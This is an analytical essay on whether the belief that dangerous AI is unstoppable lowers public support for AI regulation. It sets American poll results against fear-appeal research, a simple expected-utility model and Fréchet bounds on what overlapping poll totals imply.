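# Does fatalism about AI lower public support for AI regulation?

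## The question and the terms it turns on

Fatalism about AI is the belief that no human action can prevent dangerous AI or its harms. People who believe this may see little point in laws meant to prevent either. It is an open question whether fatalists support such laws less than other people do, and recent American opinion polls make the question puzzling.

Large majorities of Americans want AI regulated. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that about eight in ten adults in a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC called it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control. Much of the same public expects companies to build advanced AI anyway. In Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 adults, three quarters of respondents thought that AI as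 capable as skilled human experts would arrive. Fear-appeal theory, which comes from psychological research on frightening messages, predicts that people who see a danger and no way to avert it stop trying to protect themselves. This implies that a public that thinks AI is unstoppable should lose interest in regulating it, but Americans still support regulation.

The theory may not apply to politics. Or perhaps the public is not fatalistic at all, and commentators have mistaken people's predictions about AI for resignation. Distinguishing between these explanations requires defining the terms carefully.

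### Four beliefs behind the word "inevitable"

In everyday English, "fatalism" can mean either an attitude of resignation towards events that seem inevitable or the view that we are powerless to do anything other than what we actually do, which is what philosophers usually mean. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fatalism* opens with this distinction. The sense used here is closer to the philosophers' but much narrower, since a fatalist about AI may think she is free in everything else. Resignation means giving up effort or interest because one thinks effort is useless. Fatalism may or may not lead to resignation, and a definition that combined them would settle that question in advance.

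People who call AI inevitable may have any of four beliefs in mind, and a person can hold each of them without the rest.

- Advanced AI will be built. A programmer expects it within ten years, expects it to do mostly good, and thinks her government could stop it with one law if voters asked.
- Harm will follow. A nurse is sure that chatbots will injure patients, but he expects research to stall well short of advanced AI and thinks his government could ban the chatbots tomorrow.
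- Nothing can prevent it. A retired physicist doubts that anyone will ever manage to build dangerous AI, but thinks that if the science allowed it, no law, boycott or treaty would hold it back.
- One's own government, or oneself, is powerless. A voter in Iceland thinks that Washington and Beijing could halt the technology between them, and probably will, while Reykjavik has no say.

Fatalism implies powerlessness, because if nothing can prevent dangerous AI, then the physicist's own government cannot prevent it either. But someone can think their own government is powerless without being a fatalist, as the Icelander does. The programmer's belief is called expectation of development. It is the belief that advanced AI will be built, and it leaves open whether anyone could stop it or make it safe.

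People mix these beliefs together. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota whom the Associated Press interviewed about its poll, said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it," and added that AI was going to evolve. He feels personally powerless and expects AI to keep developing, but we can't tell from either remark whether he thinks Congress could control it. The forum post *Defeatism on AI regulation is counter productive* describes people who go much further and believe that AI treaties are impossible and that no country can regulate AI even at home. In response, the post lists places that have passed AI laws in the past three years, including the European Union, China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. The list is a fair answer to someone who thinks governments cannot pass AI laws, but a fatalist could accept that all these laws exist and still doubt that any of them would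 stop a dangerous system.

Pollsters and their readers also confuse predictions about AI, doubts about government and the belief that nothing can be done. Bryson Gillette asked people to predict whether advanced AI would be developed or prevented. A respondent who answers "developed" may well think that governments could stop it but will not bother. The answer "prevented" is ambiguous too, because the firm counted under it both people who credit the government and people who credit the course of the technology. RealClearPolling's *To AI or Not To AI?* reports low confidence in the federal government's ability to "properly regulate AI technology" and then describes a public that sees AI's expansion as "all but inevitable". These are different views, though readers can easily take them for a single gloomy mood. A person can doubt one government's competence without predicting that AI will expand,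 and can hold either view without believing that nothing can be done.

People also use the word to move from a factual claim to advice. In *The inevitability fetish*, the blogger jodi7768 says it carries three messages, that you can't stop AI, that you shouldn't stop it, and that you should extend it as fast as you can. She compares this to death, which nobody can stop, though hardly anyone concludes that we should hasten it.

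Being certain of an outcome doesn't make effort pointless, because the effort may be what brings the outcome about. Ancient philosophers debated this in response to the Idle Argument, which holds that if you are fated to recover from an illness, you will recover whether or not you see a doctor, and if you are fated not to recover, a doctor won't help, so seeing one is futile. The Stoic Chrysippus replied that you may be fated to recover because you saw the doctor, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy judges his reply exactly right. Similarly, someone can be certain that AI will stay under control because they are certain that voters will insist on it.

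The reply is less convincing to a fatalist in the sense used here, who already believes that the insisting will fail. But even this fatalist may want a law for reasons other than prevention, such as delaying the danger or making somebody pay for the damage. A fatalist can therefore support regulation without contradiction, and whether fatalists actually do is an empirical question.

### What supporting a policy amounts to

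"Regulation" covers at least three kinds of policy. Safety rules place duties on the firms that build or sell AI but let them continue. A typical wording, from the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), the sponsor's own summary of the Bryson Gillette survey, is regulation "like pharmaceuticals with extensive testing before deployment". A pause stops some kind of development for a time or until developers meet a condition. The same survey offered an "immediate pause" until someone proves the technology safe. A ban on superintelligence (AI far beyond the best humans) is the same kind of policy, and Chase Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026) announced the institute's campaign for one. A treaty binds governments to one another. It may contain safety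 rules or a pause, but it also needs other countries to take part.

A person can want one of these policies and reject another. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that in September 2026 Americans mostly wanted to slow AI down, very few wanted to stop it completely, and most thought the United States must develop it faster than China. Someone with those views might favour testing rules, oppose a pause that only Americans would observe, and favour a treaty that held China to the same terms.

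Policy support means a stated preference, usually in a survey, for a rule, a pause or a treaty. Stating a preference commits a person to very little. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study in seven countries, asked people how far they agreed, from 1 to 7, "that AI requires regulation". Someone who answers 6 has not named a law or accepted a trade-off, and need not believe that the regulation would work. Respondents can even back policies that exclude each other. Among people who work in AI, Bryson Gillette found that 52% favoured unrestricted development, yet heavily regulated development drew the most support of any approach. Since both had majorities, some people must have supported both.

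Political action means doing something that takes effort, such as voting on the issue, writing to a representative, donating or protesting. Fatalism could reduce political action without reducing policy support, because a fatalist might tick "strongly support" on a survey and then stay at home on election day.

### Three claims about what fatalism does

Critics of the technology industry claim that talk of inevitability weakens resistance. In *The Narrow Path*, a TED talk from April 2025, Tristan Harris says that calling something inevitable is "a self-fulfilling prophecy that breeds fatalism", while calling it difficult leaves room to look for another way. He applies this both to a public that looks away and to builders who each reason that if they don't build it, someone else will. In *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?*, Nir Eisikovits (2024) argues that companies have a motive for such talk,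 since they depend on the adoption of AI and gain when people think it necessary. His counterexample is the smartphone, which seemed a fact of life until American school districts began to ban it from classrooms.

The Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz argues more broadly that predictions are often instruments of power that help bring about the predicted outcome, according to a summary by Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI. Nigel Warburton reports in *When tech bros predict the future, boo loudly* that she sees talk of "inevitable" futures as a way of stopping the conversation. The academic debate piece *How to be ‘anti-AI’ in the 21st century* likewise treats AI as only "seemingly inevitable" and sets out ways to contest it.

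Harris, Eisikovits and Warburton base their arguments on history and on who profits. None of them measures whether people who hear that AI is inevitable become less willing to resist it. Warburton's column opens with a counterexample in which graduates in Arizona booed Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, when he told them that AI would become part of how work is done whatever path they chose.

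Fatalism could also lower support for regulation among politicians without affecting voters. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* describes a "common sense" in which AI's present course looks inevitable and regulation looks like an obstacle, and most of its examples concern people in office. Eight Democratic members of Congress wrote against SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed documentation and review duties on the largest AI companies, and the governor vetoed it. A survey of the general public would not detect an effect on politicians.

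Some people who communicate about AI risk make a different claim, that messages of doom cause their audience to disengage. They argue by analogy with climate change, where the psychologist Per Espen Stoknes, among others, has warned against apocalyptic storytelling. Harris similarly thinks many people look away from the AI race because taking it seriously would overwhelm them. But the suspected cause here is fear, and a frightening message need not be fatalistic. A campaign to ban superintelligence, for example, is alarming about the technology but assumes that governments can forbid it. Schmidt, by contrast, was fairly cheerful in his speech and quite sure that AI was coming. Doom talk might also hurt regulation without making anyone feel hopeless. The *Nature* editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* (2023) argues that the image of an all-powerful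 machine makes nations race to own it, which draws in investment and weakens the case for regulating AI firms.

Both views conflict with a reading of the polls in which fatalism does not affect support. The firm Bryson Gillette writes that "Even with the perceived inevitability of development", Americans want strong safeguards. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such safeguards, draws a similar contrast between what respondents want and the hasty, barely guarded development that about half of them expect. But Bryson Gillette's respondents had said that advanced AI would be developed, and by using the word "inevitability", the firm turned that expectation into something closer to fatalism. The survey shows that expecting AI and wanting it regulated are both common. It does not show how people who think nothing can be done answered the questions about regulation, because the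 pollsters did not ask which respondents held that view.

These claims contradict each other only if they concern the same cause and the same outcome. Talk of inevitability might discourage legislators, and doom messages might keep people away from protests, even while fatalists tell pollsters that they favour regulation. Here, the cause is the belief that nothing can prevent dangerous AI, and the outcome is public support for regulation. Political action is a separate outcome.

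### "Fatalists support regulation less" and "fatalism lowers support"

Even if a good survey identified the fatalists and found them less likely than other people to want AI regulated, it would show only an association, meaning that fatalism and lower support go together. An effect means that support would change if fatalism changed and everything else stayed the same.

Distrust of government could make support for regulation lower among fatalists even if fatalism itself has no effect on support. People who distrust government may conclude that nothing can stop AI, since government is the obvious body to do it, and they may also be reluctant to give officials new powers. Consider a hypothetical population of 1,000 people, half of whom trust the government. Regulation has the support of 80% of those who trust the government and 50% of those who distrust it, and within each group fatalists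 are as likely to support it as everyone else. The only other difference between the groups is that fatalism is more common among the distrustful.

| | Fatalists | Fatalists who want regulation | Others | Others who want regulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust government | 100 | 80 | 400 | 320 |
| Distrust government | 300 | 150 | 200 | 100 |
| Everyone | 400 | 230 (57.5%) | 600 | 420 (70%) |

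In this population, support for regulation is 12.5 percentage points lower among fatalists, but fatalism has no effect on anyone's support. If a campaign persuaded all 400 fatalists that people can stop dangerous AI, but didn't change their trust in government, the number of people who want regulation would stay at 650. Trust in government is a confounder, a third factor that influences both fatalism and support and so distorts the link between them.

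Trust in government is a plausible confounder in practice too, though the evidence is mixed. In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), an analysis of a nationally representative American survey, people with more trust in governments' regulatory power were more likely to support slowing AI down or banning some of it. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* found no link between trust in government and support for regulation. Both results may be right, because the surveys asked different questions and confidence that a government can regulate is narrower than general trust in it.

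A confounder can also hide an effect. People who dread AI may be more likely both to think it unstoppable and to want rules. A European study, *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), found that fear of AI becoming uncontrollable was associated with concern that regulation is insufficient. If dread increases both fatalism and support for regulation, fatalists could appear as supportive as other people even though their fatalism lowers their support. Causation may also run the other way, if people who dislike regulation for other reasons adopt "you can't stop it anyway" as a convenient argument.

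## What fear-appeal theory predicts about fatalism and policy support

Fear appeals are messages that try to persuade people by frightening them, such as photographs of diseased lungs on cigarette packets. Psychologists have studied them since the 1950s, mostly to find out why some change people's behaviour and others don't. Much depends on whether people believe that the recommended action works. Researchers developed theories of fear appeals with health risks in mind, but the theories also have implications for fatalists about AI, who believe that no action will work.

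### Danger control and fear control

The earliest theories treated fear as a drive that pushes people to act. They implied that a moderate amount of fear would persuade best, because people turn away from anything too frightening. Researchers abandoned this idea in the 1970s for lack of evidence. In 1970 the psychologist Howard Leventhal proposed that a frightening message starts two separate processes. In danger control, people look for ways to reduce the danger. In fear control, they try to feel less afraid, whether or not the danger shrinks. Allen and Witte (2004) point out in *Une méta-analyse des appels à la peur* that Leventhal never specified what makes people do one or the other, and that critics complained nobody could test his model.

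Ronald Rogers's protection motivation theory, published in 1975 and revised in 1983, deals only with danger control. In this theory, four beliefs determine whether people protect themselves. Suppose a smoker reads a warning about lung cancer. Her perceived threat combines how bad she thinks the disease would be (severity) and how likely she thinks she is to get it (vulnerability). The other two beliefs are about whether quitting would lower her risk (response efficacy) and whether she could manage to quit (self-efficacy).

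Rogers expected threat and efficacy to interact, so that a greater threat would motivate people more if they believed in the remedy. According to Allen and Witte, he failed to confirm this for all four beliefs at once, but experiments have usually found that severity or vulnerability interacts with at least one kind of efficacy. The theory explains when a warning succeeds, but not what people do when it fails.

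Witte (1992), in *Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals*, also tried to explain why fear appeals fail. Her extended parallel process model is now the most frequently used fear-appeal theory, according to Worthington's textbook chapter *Fear Appeals*. In the model, people first appraise the threat, and they ignore the message if they think the threat is trivial or unlikely. If they think it is serious and likely, they become afraid, and the fear prompts them to appraise efficacy, meaning whether the recommended action works and whether they can carry it out. If they believe both, they turn to danger control and usually follow the advice. If they doubt either, they conclude that trying to control the danger is useless and turn to fear control. They may deny the risk, stop thinking about it because it is too frightening, or decide that someone is trying to manipulate them and ignore the message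 out of defiance (reactance).

This can happen even when a message doesn't say that a remedy is useless. If the message mentions no remedy, people judge efficacy from past experience and existing beliefs. A fatalist who reads an alarming article about AI that doesn't discuss remedies will therefore assume that nothing can be done.

The model gives four combinations of threat and efficacy.

| | Believes the remedy works and is feasible | Doubts the remedy |
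|---|---|---|
| Sees a serious and likely danger | Danger control: follows the advice | Fear control: denial, avoidance or reactance |
| Sees little danger | Ignores the message | Ignores the message |

A fatalist who fears AI belongs in the top right cell. ORAU's *Extended Parallel Processing Model (EPPM)*, a short guide to the theory, describes people in this cell as reducing their fear "by distancing themselves from the risk emotionally or denying it". The prediction that fatalists will lose interest in regulating AI comes from this idea. But a fatalist can also belong in the bottom right cell. The retired physicist from the previous section doubted that anyone would ever build dangerous AI, so he has no fear to control, and the model predicts only that he will pay little attention.

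The model's prediction for fatalists is also less clear than the table suggests. Witte multiplies threat by efficacy, but she adds response efficacy to self-efficacy. If each kind of efficacy is scored from 0 to 10, a person who is sure that a remedy is useless but finds it very easy to carry out scores 10 out of 20, which might be enough for danger control. This is odd, because people don't take a pill they think is useless just because it is easy to swallow. Other researchers believe that lacking one kind of efficacy cancels the other. That fits better with Witte's own description, in which doubt about either kind leads to fear control. The difference matters for opinion surveys, where the action is answering a question, which everyone finds easy.

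### What the meta-analyses found

A meta-analysis averages the results of many studies. Most meta-analyses of fear appeals report a statistic called d, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual scores vary. If d is 0.3, the average person who saw the frightening message scores higher than about 62% of the comparison group. A d of 0 means the message made no difference, and a negative d means it backfired.

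Kim Witte and Mike Allen reviewed more than a hundred articles in *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (2000), which the 2004 French article condenses. Stronger fear appeals had more influence on attitudes, intentions and behaviour (r = 0.11 to 0.15, or a d of about 0.2 to 0.3). They also produced more denial, avoidance and reactance (r = 0.20). People who reacted defensively were less likely to follow the advice, and messages that inspired less confidence in the remedy produced more defensiveness, as the extended parallel process model predicts. But high threat with low efficacy still persuaded people more than low threat with low efficacy, which the model does not predict. Witte and Allen also found no significant interaction between threat and efficacy, though they suspected they had too few studies to detect one.

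Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), in *Threatening communication*, blamed the confusion on flawed methods and applied much stricter criteria, accepting only experiments that crossed high and low threat with high and low efficacy and then measured what people did rather than what they said they would do. In the six studies that qualified, raising the threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high (d = 0.31), and raising efficacy changed behaviour only when the threat was high (d = 0.71). Rogers and Witte had predicted this interaction.

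*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) is a broader meta-analysis, covering 127 articles, 248 separate samples and about 27,000 participants. The average effect of fear appeals was 0.29. It was 0.43 in the 92 samples whose messages included an efficacy statement and 0.21 in the 154 whose messages did not. The gap supports the weaker claim that fear appeals work less well without an efficacy statement, but both figures are clearly above zero, which contradicts the stronger claim that fear appeals backfire without one. The team also tested many other conditions, such as the audience's culture and whether the message mentioned death, and found none in which fear appeals backfired.

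*Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) addressed a weakness in this comparison by separating messages that leave out the remedy from messages that cast doubt on it, such as a leaflet warning that condoms can fail to prevent HIV. Only the second kind resembles fatalism. Across 158 comparisons with 19,736 participants, fear appeals had an average effect of 0.31. The effect was 0.35 when the message said that the recommended action works, 0.18 when it did not address this, and 0.23 in the 17 comparisons where it cast doubt on the action, so people still moved slightly towards the advice. The effect appeared weaker when messages also cast doubt on people's ability to carry out the action, but the difference was not significant and rested on only eight comparisons. There are few such studies, probably because researchers consider it unethical to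 persuade people that they cannot protect themselves.

### Whether hopeless fear backfires

The reviews agree that a frightening message works best on people who believe in the remedy, but they disagree about whether it works on people who don't. Peters and colleagues' six studies showed no effect on these people, while the averages of Tannenbaum and colleagues and of Bigsby and Albarracín suggest a small persuasive effect. None of the four reviews shows that frightening messages backfire on average, although Allen and Witte warn health campaigners of a "boomerang effect" in people with little confidence in themselves. They base this warning on defensive reactions they observed, which did not outweigh persuasion in their data.

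Part of the disagreement comes from what the researchers counted. Peters and colleagues looked only at behaviour, which is harder to change than a stated attitude. Tannenbaum and colleagues combined attitudes, intentions and behaviour, and they counted any message without an efficacy statement as low in efficacy, even if its readers already knew that the recommended action, such as wearing a seat belt, works. Pooling also hides conflicting results from individual experiments. In one listed in their data, by Wong and Cappella, a stronger fear appeal had no effect on 277 people who received a low-efficacy message (d = −0.01) and a large effect on 278 who received a high-efficacy one (d = 0.81). In another, by Smalec and Klingle, a stronger fear appeal backfired among people who received a low-efficacy message (d = −0.60), but this sample had 22 people. In an experiment by Wurtele and Maddux,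 fear worked best on the group whose message contained nothing about efficacy.

De Hoog, Stroebe and de Wit propose in another meta-analysis, *The impact of vulnerability to and severity of a health risk* (2007), that defensiveness might even help persuasion. In their theory, people who feel at risk want the remedy to work and so judge it generously. If the same happens with AI, some frightened people will convince themselves that a law would work instead of giving up on it.

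The backfire dispute has limited bearing on fatalism. It concerns whether people who doubt the remedy do better or worse when they are more afraid, which compares the two cells in the right-hand column of the table. Whether fatalists support regulation less than equally worried people who aren't fatalists is a comparison of the two cells in the top row. The evidence on that comparison mostly suggests that frightened people respond less when they doubt the remedy. Peters and colleagues put the difference at 0.71. Bigsby and Albarracín separately analysed 19 comparisons in which experimenters reassured some frightened people about the remedy and gave others no reassurance or discouraged them. The difference in intentions and behaviour was 0.79, which puts the average reassured person above roughly 79% of the rest. Fatalists could therefore support regulation much less than equally worried people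 who aren't fatalists, even if fear doesn't backfire.

These figures come mostly from health research, though. About four fifths of the comparisons in Bigsby and Albarracín's data concerned health, and about half involved people aged 18 to 22. The topic may matter a lot. In the same data, fear appeals had an average effect of 0.55 for cancer and 0.06 for the environment or society. Tannenbaum and colleagues, who had a similar number of environmental and social studies, found a larger effect of 0.24 for them and no clear difference between topics. AI regulation is closer to environmental and social topics than to cancer screening, and the two reviews disagree about whether fear appeals have much effect on those topics.

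### From quitting smoking to backing a law

Fear-appeal theories need some adapting before they apply to support for AI regulation. A smoker who heeds a warning has to go through the difficulty of quitting herself, and she gets most of the benefit. Telling a pollster that she supports AI safety rules would take her almost no effort. Legislators would have to write the rules and officials would have to enforce them, while companies would bear much of the cost and everyone would share any gain in safety. Witte (1995), in *Generating Effective Risk Messages*, extended her model to environmental risks, but the model still centres on an individual facing a risk and a recommended response.

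Self-efficacy hardly varies between people answering an opinion survey, because everyone can answer the question. Whether this weakens the prediction depends on which kind of efficacy matters, and researchers disagree about that. Ruiter, Kessels, Peters and Kok, in *Sixty years of fear appeal research* (2014), conclude that self-efficacy is especially important for getting people to protect themselves. If so, findings about health behaviour will transfer poorly to opinion surveys. Bigsby and Albarracín found instead that information about self-efficacy added nothing once a message said that the remedy works. But only one of the 84 manuscripts they used had varied the two kinds of information independently, and an earlier meta-analysis they list, by Sheeran and colleagues, points the other way. It found an effect of 0.38 for interventions that raised only people's confidence in the remedy,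 compared with 0.98 for those that also raised their confidence in themselves.

In the case of policy support, response efficacy is the belief that a policy, such as a testing requirement, a pause or a treaty, would make AI safer if governments carried it out. A fatalist doubts this about every policy, so if response efficacy is the belief that matters, fatalism should reduce support.

Fear control is harder to apply to surveys about AI policy. Denying the risk lets a smoker avoid the misery of quitting, but opposing an AI law brings no comparable relief. A survey respondent also can't easily avoid the subject, since the interviewer has just raised it. She might answer "don't know", insist that the danger is hype, or resent the question. She might also support the law because it is comforting to think that someone else will deal with the problem. Answering a survey is also a single act, and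 Tannenbaum and colleagues found that fear appeals worked better for one-off actions such as vaccination (0.43) than for repeated ones such as exercise (0.21). These differences suggest that the health literature overstates how much hopelessness would reduce support in a survey, though it may better describe political action that takes more effort.

### Which beliefs should lower support

An older theory by the psychologist Stephen Sutton can be used to work out which kinds of pessimism matter. It treats the response to a fear appeal as a choice in which people pick the option with the best expected result. Allen and Witte describe its main factors as how bad the danger is, how much the recommended action changes the danger's probability, and how confident people are that they can carry out the action. They found that threat and efficacy had separate effects and did not interact, which they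 judged to fit the theory well, although earlier experiments had given it little support.

Applied to a law, the theory needs five quantities. Let p be the chance of serious harm from AI without the law and q the chance with it. Let H be how bad the harm would be, B any other benefit of the law, such as compensation for victims, and C its cost. A person who reasons this way supports the law if

(p − q) × H + B > C.

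The difference p − q measures response efficacy. A strict fatalist thinks p and q are equal for every law, so the first term is zero however severe the harm. She therefore supports a law only if its other benefits exceed its cost.

People who expect advanced AI to arrive can still have a reason to support regulation. The programmer in the previous section, who expected advanced AI but thought her government could stop it, might put the chance of serious harm at 20% without a testing law and 5% with it. That difference gives her a reason to want the law, even though she is certain about the technology. The nurse who was sure that chatbots would injure patients has an even stronger reason to want a ban, because he puts the chance of harm close to 100% without a ban and close to 0 with one. Expecting harm raises the perceived threat, and fear-appeal theory predicts that this increases support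 if the harm seems preventable.

The voter in Iceland thought that only Washington and Beijing could halt AI. For him, p and q are the same under an Icelandic pause, so he should see little point in it. They differ a lot under a treaty between the great powers. The theory predicts that someone like him will be lukewarm about national measures and keen on international ones. Averaging his answers across policies would hide both effects.

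Now suppose a person believes that a law would work but that lobbyists will never let it pass. Let r be the chance of its passing. The expected value of the law is then

r × [(p − q) × H + B − C],

and as long as r is above zero, it has no effect on whether this is positive or negative. The pessimist should still say yes to the pollster, because the question concerns what she wants and not what she expects. Her pessimism does reduce what she can hope to achieve by campaigning. The same goes for Ron Theusch, the truck driver from Minnesota. Feeling personally powerless is a matter of self-efficacy, and it gives him a reason to stay at home but no reason to oppose a law that others would carry out.

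Doubts about enforcement fall in between. A respondent who distrusts officials answers like a fatalist if she imagines the law as her own government would enforce it, because her distrust makes q almost as high as p. If she instead imagines every company obeying the law, her distrust doesn't affect her answer. Two people with the same beliefs could therefore give different answers because they read the question differently. Collective efficacy, the belief that people acting together can bring about a result, is ambiguous in the same way, since it may concern getting a law passed or making it work.

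The formula also implies that fatalists lose their reason to support a treaty only if they think it would make no difference to the risk, or too little to justify the treaty's drawbacks. Most people would call someone a fatalist if she thought disaster had a 90% chance without a treaty and an 88% chance with one. But if she also thinks the disaster would kill millions, that two-point reduction is reason enough to support the treaty. A survey that groups "very hard to prevent" with "impossible to prevent" will mix these two kinds of people, and may find little effect even if strict fatalism has a large one.

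This derivation assumes that respondents weigh costs and benefits, which most people don't do carefully when they answer a poll. It still shows that believing the policy would fail gives someone a reason to withdraw support, while the beliefs that AI is coming, that it will do harm, and that politicians won't act only sound discouraging.

### Rival predictions

Other mechanisms could link fatalism to policy support without fear, or could remove the link. One is rationalisation, where people come to like what they think is bound to happen. In *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo*, Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002) found that before the 2000 American presidential election, partisans rated either candidate's victory as more desirable the more likely it seemed. If this extends to AI, people who are certain that advanced AI is coming will like it more and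 see less need to restrict it.

Unlike fear-appeal theory, this account predicts that expecting AI to arrive is enough to lower support for regulation, even among people who don't believe its harms are unavoidable. But they may have to be completely certain that it will arrive. Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012), in *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, found that people rationalised a restriction, such as a lower speed limit, when it was definitely coming, but resented it when it might not happen. If the same pattern holds for AI, people who think it will probably arrive could become more hostile to it, while those who are certain would accept it. The studies concern candidates and government restrictions, so applying them to a technology is a guess. Rationalisation could also increase support for regulation, since people who think an AI law is certain to pass may come to like it.

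Alternatively, many people may answer poll questions about regulation to express disapproval of AI or to blame the companies that build it, rather than to predict what works. They might support a ban for the same reason that graduates booed Eric Schmidt, presumably without thinking that booing would stop AI. In Sutton's terms, this expression is part of B, a benefit that supporters get whether or not the law prevents anything. If most support is expressive, p − q will hardly matter, and fatalists will favour regulation as much as other people who are equally angry, or possibly more if they blame the companies for having made the danger unstoppable. Expressive support should depend on whether people think someone is at fault, and it should persist even for a law that the respondent has just called useless.

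People who think AI is unstoppable may also want rules that soften its effects. People who live near a fault line have more reason to want insurance and building codes because nobody can stop an earthquake. For AI, the equivalents include compensation for people whom an AI system injures, support for workers who lose their jobs, and a duty on companies to pay for damage. Strict fatalists can want all of these. Other people think that nobody can stop advanced AI but that good rules could make it less harmful. They are not fatalists in the sense used here, though a pollster who asks only whether AI can be stopped would count them as fatalists. They have reason to support testing and safety standards but not a pause. If this group is large, people who call AI unstoppable will support safety rules at least as much as others do, and will support pauses less.

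These mechanisms can operate at once and cancel each other out, so finding equal support among fatalists and others would not show that fatalism has no effect. Researchers would need to test for the more specific patterns each mechanism predicts. The extended parallel process model implies that the gap in support widens with fear and that frightened fatalists avoid the topic or deny the risk. Rationalisation implies that people who are certain AI will arrive also see more good in it. If support is expressive, it rises and falls with blame. If it reflects a wish to soften AI's effects, it would differ between policies.

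The table shows how each theory predicts fatalists' support will compare with that of otherwise similar people. For rationalisation, it compares people who are certain that advanced AI will come with people who are not.

| Theory | Safety rules | Pause | Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection motivation theory | Lower, if people see the rules as prevention | Lower | Lower |
| Extended parallel process model | Lower among those who fear AI, little difference among the rest | Same as for safety rules | Same as for safety rules |
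| Sutton's expected-utility theory | Lower, except for rules with other benefits such as compensation | Lower, unless delay alone is worth the cost | Lower, unless it brings benefits besides prevention |
| Rationalisation | Slightly lower or no different, since AI goes ahead anyway | Lower | Lower if the treaty halts development |
| Expressive support | No different, or higher where people blame companies | No different, or higher where people blame companies | No different |
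| Softening the effects | No different or higher | Lower | Lower for a treaty that halts AI, no different or higher for one that shares the costs of harm |

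## What polls can show when fatalism and support are both common

Fear-appeal theory and its rivals differ on whether fatalists support regulation less than otherwise similar people do. Pollsters seldom publish that comparison. They publish totals for the whole public, such as the share of adults who expect advanced AI and the share who want it regulated. Fatalism could still lower support even when both totals are high. The 2025 survey that Bryson Gillette ran for the Future of Life Institute is the easiest to misread as evidence that fatalism does no harm to support, though its totals do rule out some possibilities.

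### The Future of Life Institute survey

Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025, reaching them by text message and through a survey panel. The firm weighted the answers to match the national population and gives a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. Respondents read a description of "expert-level AI", meaning autonomous systems that match skilled human experts at tasks such as scientific research, medical diagnosis and corporate strategy. They also read one of "superhuman AI", meaning systems that far exceed the best humans at nearly all mental work.

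Of these respondents, 75% expected someone to develop expert-level AI, 15% thought something would prevent it, and 10% were not sure. For superhuman AI, the figures were 67%, 23% and 11%. The firm's phrase "perceived inevitability of development" refers to the 75% and the 67%. About half of respondents expected expert-level AI to arrive with minimal safeguards. The Future of Life Institute reports that 73% supported "slow, heavily regulated" development, with 12% opposed, and that 64% supported an immediate pause until someone proves the technology safe.

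The institute has an interest in these results, because it campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI and reads the survey as "a clear mandate for policymakers and industry leaders". But pollsters with no such campaign find similar levels of support for the policies. The descriptions were also fairly balanced, covering both the benefits that proponents expect and the risks that critics fear.

The expectation figures are less reliable. Bryson Gillette's respondents read that several companies were working on expert-level AI and that many researchers thought superhuman AI could follow within months or weeks, which may have encouraged them to predict that both would arrive. In spring 2026, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adult citizens how AI would compare with professionals at particular jobs in ten years. It found that 47% thought AI would at least equal people at scientific research, 49% at diagnosing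 medical conditions and 33% at running a business. Those jobs closely resemble items in Bryson Gillette's description of expert-level AI, which 49% of its respondents expected within two years. The share of Americans who expect advanced AI evidently depends a good deal on how the pollster describes it.

### What two totals imply about their overlap

Neither the firm nor the institute reports how many people both expected expert-level AI and wanted heavy regulation, but the totals set a minimum. Of every 100 adults, 75 expect expert-level AI and 73 want heavy regulation. Even if all of the other 25 want heavy regulation, the remaining 48 supporters must expect expert-level AI. So at least 48% of adults hold both views, which is 64% of those who expect expert-level AI (48 ÷ 75).

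If E% of people hold one view and S% hold another, at least (E + S − 100)% hold both. The minimum is zero if the sum is below 100, and the maximum is the smaller of E% and S%. Statisticians call these limits Fréchet bounds. Since 75% of adults expect expert-level AI and 64% support the pause, at least 39% of adults (75 + 64 − 100) do both. That is at least 52% of those who expect expert-level AI.

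The totals alone therefore show that most people who expect expert-level AI support heavy regulation. If sampling error had made both totals 2.2 points too high, the minimum share supporting heavy regulation would still be 60%, although the minimum share supporting the pause would fall to just under half. Only 12% of adults opposed heavy regulation, so even if all of them expected expert-level AI, they would make up 16% of the people who do.

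The same totals are almost no help in determining whether people who expect AI support regulation less than other people do. At one extreme, if all 25 people outside the group want heavy regulation, support is 64% inside the group and 100% outside it, a gap of −36 points. At the other, if all 73 supporters belong to the group, support is 97% inside it and zero outside, a gap of +97 points.

| Group (share of adults) | Policy (share of adults who support it) | Support within the group | Gap between the group and everyone else |
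|---|---|---|---|
| Expect expert-level AI (75%) | Heavy regulation (73%) | 64% to 97% | −36 to +97 points |
| Expect expert-level AI (75%) | Immediate pause (64%) | 52% to 85% | −48 to +85 points |
| Expect superhuman AI (67%) | Heavy regulation (73%) | 60% to 100% | −40 to +82 points |
| Expect superhuman AI (67%) | Immediate pause (64%) | 46% to 96% | −54 to +96 points |
| Expect expert-level AI with minimal safeguards (about 50%) | Heavy regulation (73%) | 46% to 100% | −54 to +54 points |
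| Expect expert-level AI with minimal safeguards (about 50%) | Immediate pause (64%) | 28% to 100% | −72 to +72 points |

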